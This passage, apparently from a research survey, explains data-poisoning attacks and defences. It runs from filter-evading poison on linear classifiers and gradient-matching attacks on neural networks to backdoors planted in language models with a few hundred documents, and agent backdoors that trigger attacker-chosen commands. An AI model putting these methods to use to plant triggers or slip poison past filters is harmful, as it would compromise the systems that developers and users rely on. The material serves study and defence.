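Koh and colleagues then designed attacks to evade five common filters, each of which discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class:

| The filter removes points that | How the poison passes |
|---|---|
| Lie far from their class average | It stays just inside the permitted distance |
| Lie far from it along the line joining the two averages | It stays within that limit too |
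| Lie far from their five nearest neighbours | It forms tight clusters |
| Lie outside the data's main directions of variation | A cluster can become one of those directions |
| Have a large loss under a model trained on all the data | The model learns to fit the cluster |

The 2020 survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* says the guarantee behind some outlier filters covers any single point with a large effect on the model. Clustered poison spreads that effect across many points, each of which looks normal beside the others.

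In principle, an attacker can cluster poison points without weakening the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that if any set of poison points can make a two-class support vector machine learn certain parameters, copies of just two points, one per class, can do the same. The filter's permitted region must be convex, so that it contains the average of any points inside it. Under the hinge loss, every point that violates the margin pulls on the weights in proportion to its position, so ten such points with the same label have the same total pull as ten copies of their average. The attacker can add a little noise to each copy to evade a defender who deletes exact duplicates.

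Their fastest attack avoids solving the bilevel program. The attacker first picks decoy parameters that give a high test error but still fit the clean training data fairly well. The attacker then only has to find two permitted points whose gradients cancel the clean data's gradient at those parameters, so that training stops there. The attacker can also require the poison to have a low loss under the decoy parameters, so that it passes the loss filter. On Enron, this attack reached 17% error in 27 seconds, compared with 286 minutes for gradient ascent.

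With 3% poisoned data, the new attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, whichever of the five filters the defender used. An older type of gradient attack, whose points stayed within the permitted region but were not clustered, raised the error on Enron to no more than 10%. The error on the digits barely rose, as expected from the 2017 upper bound.

The attacker in these tests knew the test examples and optimised the poison against them, so the error on new emails might be lower. Even so, the results cast doubt on TRIM, which relies on much the same signal as the loss filter. They also complicate the advice to strengthen the penalty on large weights. Koh and colleagues found that a stronger penalty can make a model more vulnerable, because the model can no longer fit the few poisoned points, so they keep shifting its weights. A victim should therefore use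 trusted data to check the effect of a stronger penalty, as Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did in their experiments.

Trusted data can also help with filtering. The 2020 survey describes a defence that fits a separate outlier detector to trusted examples of each class. Poisoned points then cannot pass as normal just by being close to each other, but they can still evade detection by staying within the detector's limits.

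### Why the same attack does more harm to some datasets

Suya and colleagues linked the different results for the 1-versus-7 digits and the Enron emails to the gap between the classes and the width of the permitted region. Results on their other datasets, again with 3% poison and no defence, broadly fit the same pattern. Adult is a set of census records, and "Enron, filtered" leaves out the 3% of emails closest to the clean model's boundary.

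| Dataset | Clean error, % | Rise, points | Gap in standard deviations | Gap as a share of the permitted width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron, filtered | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

A low clean error is no sign of safety. The filtered emails had the lowest clean error and suffered the largest rise, while Adult began with an error above 20% and barely changed. (Adult's gap looks larger than it really is, because these measurements leave out examples that the clean model misclassifies.)

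Suya and colleagues showed why the gap matters by working out the best possible attack on two classes that follow normal distributions along a line. The attacker puts all the poison at the two ends of the permitted range, with the wrong labels. This either shifts the boundary or, if the range is wide enough, reverses the model's predictions. By their formula, shifting the boundary by half a standard deviation raises the error only from 0.14% to 0.32% when the class averages are six standard deviations apart. When they are two apart, the same shift raises it from 15.9% to 18.8%, and a reversal would raise it to 84%.

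A filter narrows the permitted range but cannot separate overlapping classes. When Suya and colleagues filtered the Enron emails by distance from the class averages, the gap grew from 1% to 11% of the permitted width, a larger share than in the unfiltered Dogfish data. The attack still raised the error by 25.6 points, more than three times the rise on Dogfish. For emails like these, better features may therefore protect a model more than a stricter filter would.

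### Guarantees for a single prediction

A limit on average error does not rule out a large error in one patient's dose. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) reduced certifying regression against poisoning to certifying classification. The median is one way to connect the two, because checking whether the median prediction exceeds a given dose amounts to taking a majority vote among the predictions.

Suppose a hospital splits its records into nine parts, trains a model on each and uses the median prediction. For one patient, the nine models predict weekly doses of 26, 27, 28 and so on up to 34 mg, so the hospital prescribes 30 mg. If two of the parts were poisoned, the attacker could have set two of the predictions to any value. Undoing those changes could move the median by at most two places, so the dose without poison must lie between 28 and 32 mg.

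Splitting the data leaves each model with less to learn from, as it does in PORE, the guarantee for recommenders. Poisoned records spread over five or more parts can also move the median to any value. For the warfarin data, the hospital could keep all of a contributor's records in the same part, so that a dishonest contributor could corrupt only one model, however many false records they supplied.

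## From classical models to neural networks and language models

The gradient method that Biggio and colleagues used against support vector machines in 2012 led directly to the first attacks that poisoned neural networks with optimised training examples. Backdoors have a different origin, and some of the researchers who introduced them in 2017 did no optimisation. They stamped a mark on training images, changed the labels and trained the network as usual. The largest experiments on poisoning language models also use unoptimised documents.

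### Why the implicit gradient breaks down

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. The last layer is usually a linear classifier, and the earlier layers turn the raw input, such as an image's pixels, into the features that this classifier uses. Training adjusts the weights in every layer by gradient descent.

The implicit gradient, −H⁻¹M, predicts how the trained parameters change when a poison point moves. It relies on three assumptions that are unsafe for a neural network: that training has reached an exact optimum, that the victim's training would reach the same optimum, and that H, the matrix of second derivatives, has an inverse.

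If two neurons in a layer swap places and keep their connections, the network computes the same function, so a layer of ten neurons has 3.6 million equivalent arrangements. Other optima compute different functions, and which one the victim reaches depends on the random starting weights and the order of the examples.

Training also tends to stop before it reaches an optimum. H can then have negative eigenvalues, meaning the loss curves downwards in some directions. If one eigenvalue is −0.01, for example, dividing by it magnifies the predicted response in that direction a hundredfold and gives it the wrong sign.

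The size of H is a further problem. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) attacks a digit recogniser that is small by modern standards but has over 450,000 weights, so H would have about 200 billion entries. The attacker can avoid storing H, because the product Hv is approximately (∇L(θ + hv) − ∇L(θ))/h for a small h. In the earlier least-squares example, the gradient of L is 6w − 4. Raising w by 0.1 raises the gradient by 0.6, and 0.6/0.1 = 6, which is the value of H. This saves memory, but the attacker still has to train the network very precisely and retrain it after every move.

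### Running the training backwards

Muñoz-González and colleagues, who included Biggio, dropped the requirement of an exact optimum. They treat training as a fixed number of gradient steps and differentiate those steps, as Tang and colleagues later did for recommenders. Ordinary unrolling stores the parameters from every step. Back-gradient optimisation saves that memory by recovering them in reverse order:

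1. Train for T steps, keep only the final parameters, and set a vector g to the gradient of the harm, ∇θV.
2. Add −αMᵀg to the gradient for the poison point, where α is the step size.
3. Replace g with g − αHg.
4. Undo one training step by adding α∇θL to the parameters, then return to step 2 until all T steps are undone.

If the harm in the least-squares example is the slope itself, g starts at 1. With α = 0.1 and training starting from the trained slope, the first three rounds add −0.233, −0.093 and −0.037. The total, −0.364, equals the result from unrolling, and further rounds bring it closer to the implicit gradient of −0.389.

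The printed algorithm reverses training only approximately, because it undoes each step with the gradient at the parameters after the step instead of those before it. With α = 0.1, a training step takes the slope from 1 to 0.8, and undoing it gives 0.88 instead of 1. With α = 0.01, the error is about 0.001.

The attack worked on small models. When poison made up 15% of the training data in a spam dataset, error rose to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and to 25% for a network with ten hidden neurons. The attack on the larger digit recogniser was the first to take account of every layer of a deep network, but ten poisoned images among 1,000 did not raise the error significantly. The same number raised a logistic regression model's error from 2% to 4.3%. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggested that deep networks might be more resilient, but they tested only one network on three digits.

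### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, wanted to explain a model's predictions by finding the training examples responsible for them. They used a method from robust statistics that asks how the parameters would change if one example z counted slightly more in training. If ε is the extra weight, then:

dθ\*/dε = −H⁻¹∇θL(z, θ\*)

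Setting ε to −1 estimates the effect of removing the example without retraining. In the least-squares example, the poison point contributes 1.667 to the gradient and H is 6, so the formula predicts that removing the poison will raise the slope by 0.278. The true rise is 0.333. The estimate is too low because removing the poison also reduces H from 6 to 5.

The formula's error grows when several examples are removed at once. With two copies of the poison, it predicts 71% of the true change, and with five copies only half. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) proposed a correction for groups of examples that improved the estimates for linear models.

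To apply the method to neural networks, Koh and Liang add a small constant to the diagonal of H when H has negative eigenvalues. They tested this on a network with 2,616 weights that had not finished converging. The predicted and actual effects of removing single images had a correlation of 0.86. Each retraining run started from the existing weights, so the test does not measure how well the method predicts the effect of removing an image when training starts from new random weights.

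An attacker who varies the contents of a training example instead of its weight uses the same gradient as the 2012 attack on support vector machines, and Koh and Liang call their attack "mathematically equivalent" to that one. They took a large image network, froze every layer except the last, and trained that layer on 1,800 photographs to tell dogs from fish. The clean model classified 591 of 600 test photographs correctly. For 57% of those 591, imperceptibly changing one training photograph made the retrained model misclassify the test photograph. Changing two worked for 77%, and changing ten worked for all but one.

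Freezing the other layers avoids most of the difficulties, because training then fits only a logistic regression on 2,048 features. This is a convex problem like those the classical attacks were designed for. The regression also has more weights than training examples, as in the 2012 experiment on digits, so a single image has an unusually large influence on it.

### Matching features instead of differentiating the training

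Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, found a simpler attack on the same task. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify a particular fish photograph, t, as a dog. The attacker starts with a photograph of a dog, b, and looks for an image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f gives the features that the last layer uses. The second term keeps the image looking like the dog, so an honest person will label it "dog". The first makes its features almost identical to those of the fish. To fit the label, the last layer has to move its boundary until the poison is on the dog side, and the fish usually ends up there too.

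The attacker needs to know the network but not the victim's training data, and never differentiates through the training process. The attack succeeded on all 1,099 test photographs using one poisoned image each, and reduced overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points on average.

The attack is much harder when the victim retrains every layer, because the earlier layers learn to give the poison the features of an ordinary member of its labelled class. This separates the poison from the target again, while the decision boundary hardly moves. Shafahi and colleagues therefore used about 50 poisoned images and blended a faint copy of the target into each, which raised the success rate to as much as 60%. The victim still started from pretrained weights in these experiments.

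Feature collision also depends on the attacker knowing f. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes it as reliable in that case, but different networks compute different features, so the paper proposes computing poison on several networks at once.

### Matching gradients

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack on victims who train a whole network from random weights. It states the problem as a bilevel program, citing the 2012 attack, but does not solve it directly.

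If the attacker could add the target image to the training data with the wrong label, the victim would learn that label by ordinary gradient descent. The attacker instead alters correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient, p, points in nearly the same direction as the gradient g that the mislabelled target would have produced. The attacker minimises:

1 − (g · p)/(‖g‖‖p‖)

For example, if g is (3, 4) and p is (4, 3), this loss is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. A small training step of size α along −p then reduces the loss on the wrong label by about 24α, so the victim learns the wrong label without training on the target.

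The attacker computes the gradients on one pretrained network with fixed weights. The argument holds only if the gradients stay aligned throughout the victim's training, which nothing guarantees. In a test on one type of network, the average alignment stayed positive with poisoned data but turned negative with clean data.

The decoy attack on linear classifiers by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang used a similar shortcut to make training end at parameters the attacker chose. Here, the poison steers training without determining the final parameters.

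An earlier attack, MetaPoison, unrolled a few training steps on 24 networks. Geiping and colleagues estimate that this takes as much computation as nearly 9,000 passes through the training data, or over 500 days on a single processor for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Gradient matching took less than four hours. When they altered 0.05% of the photographs in ImageNet, changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 levels, 80% of the attacks on one standard network succeeded.

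The attacker also has to account for data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping of images during training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, every attack succeeded when the victim trained without augmentation, but only 32.5% succeeded when the victim used it. The success rate against victims using augmentation rose to 91% when the attacker applied random crops and flips while computing the poison.

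### The same attacks under the same conditions

These papers used different networks, datasets and limits on the poison, so their success rates are hard to compare. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, first reproduced several attacks in conditions close to the original ones, then tested them under common rules. No pixel could change by more than 8 levels, and the attacker could poison 1% of CIFAR-10. The table gives success rates in percent:

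| Attack | Near-original conditions | Last layer retrained, known network | Last layer retrained, unknown network | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Convex polytope | 88 | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Bullseye polytope | – | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Gradient matching | – | – | – | 26 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | 5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 |

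The two polytope attacks surround the target's features with those of several poisoned images. The two backdoor attacks use triggers that are hidden or faint in the training images.

Only gradient matching worked reasonably often against networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Geiping and colleagues raised its average success rate to 41% on the same benchmark by computing the poison on several types of network, including the victims' own types. On a second dataset, bullseye polytope succeeded 44% of the time and gradient matching 32%, although that comparison used only 25 trials.

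The attacks were fragile in other ways. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 51% when the victim used a more common training algorithm and data augmentation, and to 7% when the target image was a mirror image of the one the attacker had used. The drop to 7% matters because an attacker who wants a camera to misidentify a car cannot know exactly which picture the camera will take.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied the size of the training set while keeping 1% of it poisoned. Success rates changed considerably, with no consistent trend. A percentage alone is therefore a poor measure of the attacker's budget, even for one attack on one type of data.

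### Backdoors without a bilevel program

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network, or downloads one that is already trained. The customer will test the network on clean examples, so a malicious trainer has to keep its ordinary accuracy high. Their method is simple:

1. Copy a random share of the training images.
2. Add the trigger, such as a few bright pixels in one corner, to each copy.
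3. Give each copy the label that the attacker wants.
4. Train on the original images and the copies together.

On handwritten digits, the poisoned network classified marked digits as the next digit up more than 99% of the time, as the attacker intended. Its error on clean digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without poisoned data. A yellow square on a stop sign made a poisoned traffic sign detector classify it as a speed limit sign 90% of the time. The detector made the same mistake on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it.

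The attacker doesn't need to search for strong poison because the trigger is absent from the clean data, so the poison doesn't have to outweigh that data. Suppose the model in the least-squares example also has a feature z, which is 1 for the poison and 0 for the clean points. The model can then fit all three points exactly, with the clean data's slope of 1 and a weight of −2 on z. Its predictions are correct on clean inputs and drop by 2 whenever the trigger is present.

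The backdoor partly survived when a user adapted the American detector to Swedish signs by retraining its last layers. On Swedish signs with the trigger, accuracy was 62%, compared with 70% for a network adapted from a detector without the backdoor. The widely quoted drop of 25 percentage points came from a version in which the attacker had also multiplied some of the weights by 20. This attacker controls the training and so has much more power than an outsider who submits data.

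### What the references and methods show

The papers' references and methods give a fairly clear picture of what came from the classical attacks:

| Work | How the attacker makes the poison | Use of the 2012 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Muñoz-González and colleagues | Differentiates the training steps | Extends it, with Biggio as a co-author |
| Koh and Liang | Uses the implicit gradient on the last layer | Calls its own attack equivalent |
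| Shafahi and colleagues | Matches the target's features | Cites it as related work |
| Geiping and colleagues | Matches the target's gradient | Cites it for the bilevel program |
| Gu and colleagues | Adds a trigger and changes the label | Does not cite it |

The first two works use the classical method or a direct extension of it. Feature collision and gradient matching also compute poison by optimisation, but they use a different calculation because the original requires too much computation or is too unreliable for deep networks.

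*BadNets* draws on an older part of the field. It cites attacks on spam filters and intrusion detectors, and takes the term "training set poisoning" from the 2011 survey by Huang, Joseph and colleagues. Its poisoned examples follow a hand-written rule, as the dictionary emails and shilling profiles do. Gu and colleagues don't cite the 2012 attack, though they may have known about it, and their method doesn't depend on it.

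Later attacks combined the two lines of work. For example, the hidden-trigger backdoor in the benchmark uses feature collision to plant a trigger without showing it in the training images. BackTime, the backdoor attack on forecasters, computes its triggers by approximately solving a bilevel program.

The attacks on recommenders, multi-task learners and autoregressive forecasters contributed much less than the attack on support vector machines. Koh and Liang list the 2016 recommender attack among the extensions of the 2012 method, and Geiping and colleagues mention it as an application. None of the five works builds on the multi-task or autoregressive attacks. Recommender research itself drew on later work when Fang and colleagues adopted influence functions in 2020.

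### Language models and the number of poisoned documents

Developers pretrain language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web, and then train them further to follow instructions. Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. For a large model, writing and publishing that much text would be impractical.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned. The researchers came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models were trained on more text, usually about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per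 parameter. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each containing ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers measured success by the increase in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. They counted an increase of 50 as a success, and the successful attacks ended with increases of more than 200.

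The least-squares model with a trigger helps explain why the amount of clean data might matter so little. Suppose training takes one gradient step per example, with a step size of 0.01, and the clean data keep the slope at 1. Each poisoned example moves the trigger's weight 1% of the remaining distance towards −2. The weight reaches −1.27 after 100 poisoned examples and −1.84 after 250, whether there are a thousand clean examples or a billion, because the clean examples never change that weight.

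Language models are more complicated, because clean text can alter the weights that detect a trigger. In a second experiment, the researchers resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen, not their share of the data, but further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

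They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a study of fine-tuning backdoors, cites this result to explain why a small number of poisoned examples can work even among far more clean ones.

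"Near-constant" is a reasonable description of the number of poisoned documents required, though the main experiment cannot rule out slow growth. The number could have risen from just over 100 to 250 while the training data grew about twentyfold. At that rate, poisoning a model trained on 100 times more text than the largest model tested would take about 1,000 documents, which is still very few.

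The more serious limitation is that Souly and colleagues tested only a narrow range of behaviours. Writing gibberish and changing language are easy to learn and measure, and the study left open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data. It also did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

### Backdoors in agents

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker.

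The backdoor survived the clean training, and larger models were more vulnerable. With one kind of trigger, the smallest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of the test prompts, the middle one on 52% and the largest on 93%. With another kind, the figures were 2%, 4% and 10.5%. Without a trigger, the models almost never produced the command, and their ordinary abilities were unaffected.

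Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works makes it look more reliable than it is. A 93% success rate on this measure could mean a rate as low as 8% per attempt. Even so, the attacker may need only one success, and an agent that encounters the trigger many times gives the attacker many chances.

The attack also used 100 million poisoned tokens (one-thousandth of 100 billion), about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents that produced gibberish. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents and used the less effective trigger, the largest model ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. This suggests that complex behaviour requires more poison. Every model trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment does not show whether the number of documents needed stays constant as the data grow.

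### Defences at this scale

The defences for classical models work poorly against this problem. With 0.00016% of the data poisoned, the upper bound on loss that Steinhardt, Koh and Liang derived for linear classifiers would rise by only 0.0016, even if the worst permitted point had a loss of 1,000. A similar guarantee for language models would not help, because it would limit the loss on clean data, where the trigger does not appear.

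Training separate models on parts of the data and taking a majority vote of their outputs is no more practical. If each of 250 poisoned documents could corrupt a different model, the developer would need at least 501 models for the clean ones to outnumber the corrupted ones. Splitting the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model in the 2025 study among 501 models would give each about 0.5 billion, less than a tenth of the smallest training set in that study.

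Training text can be filtered, but the filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document. Souly and colleagues suggest that continued training on clean data may eventually remove some backdoors, although it did not do so in the agent experiments. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they happen, for example by restricting what it can access and asking a person to confirm risky commands. These checks do not require finding the poison or knowing the trigger, but they do not protect against a backdoor that makes the model write harmful text.
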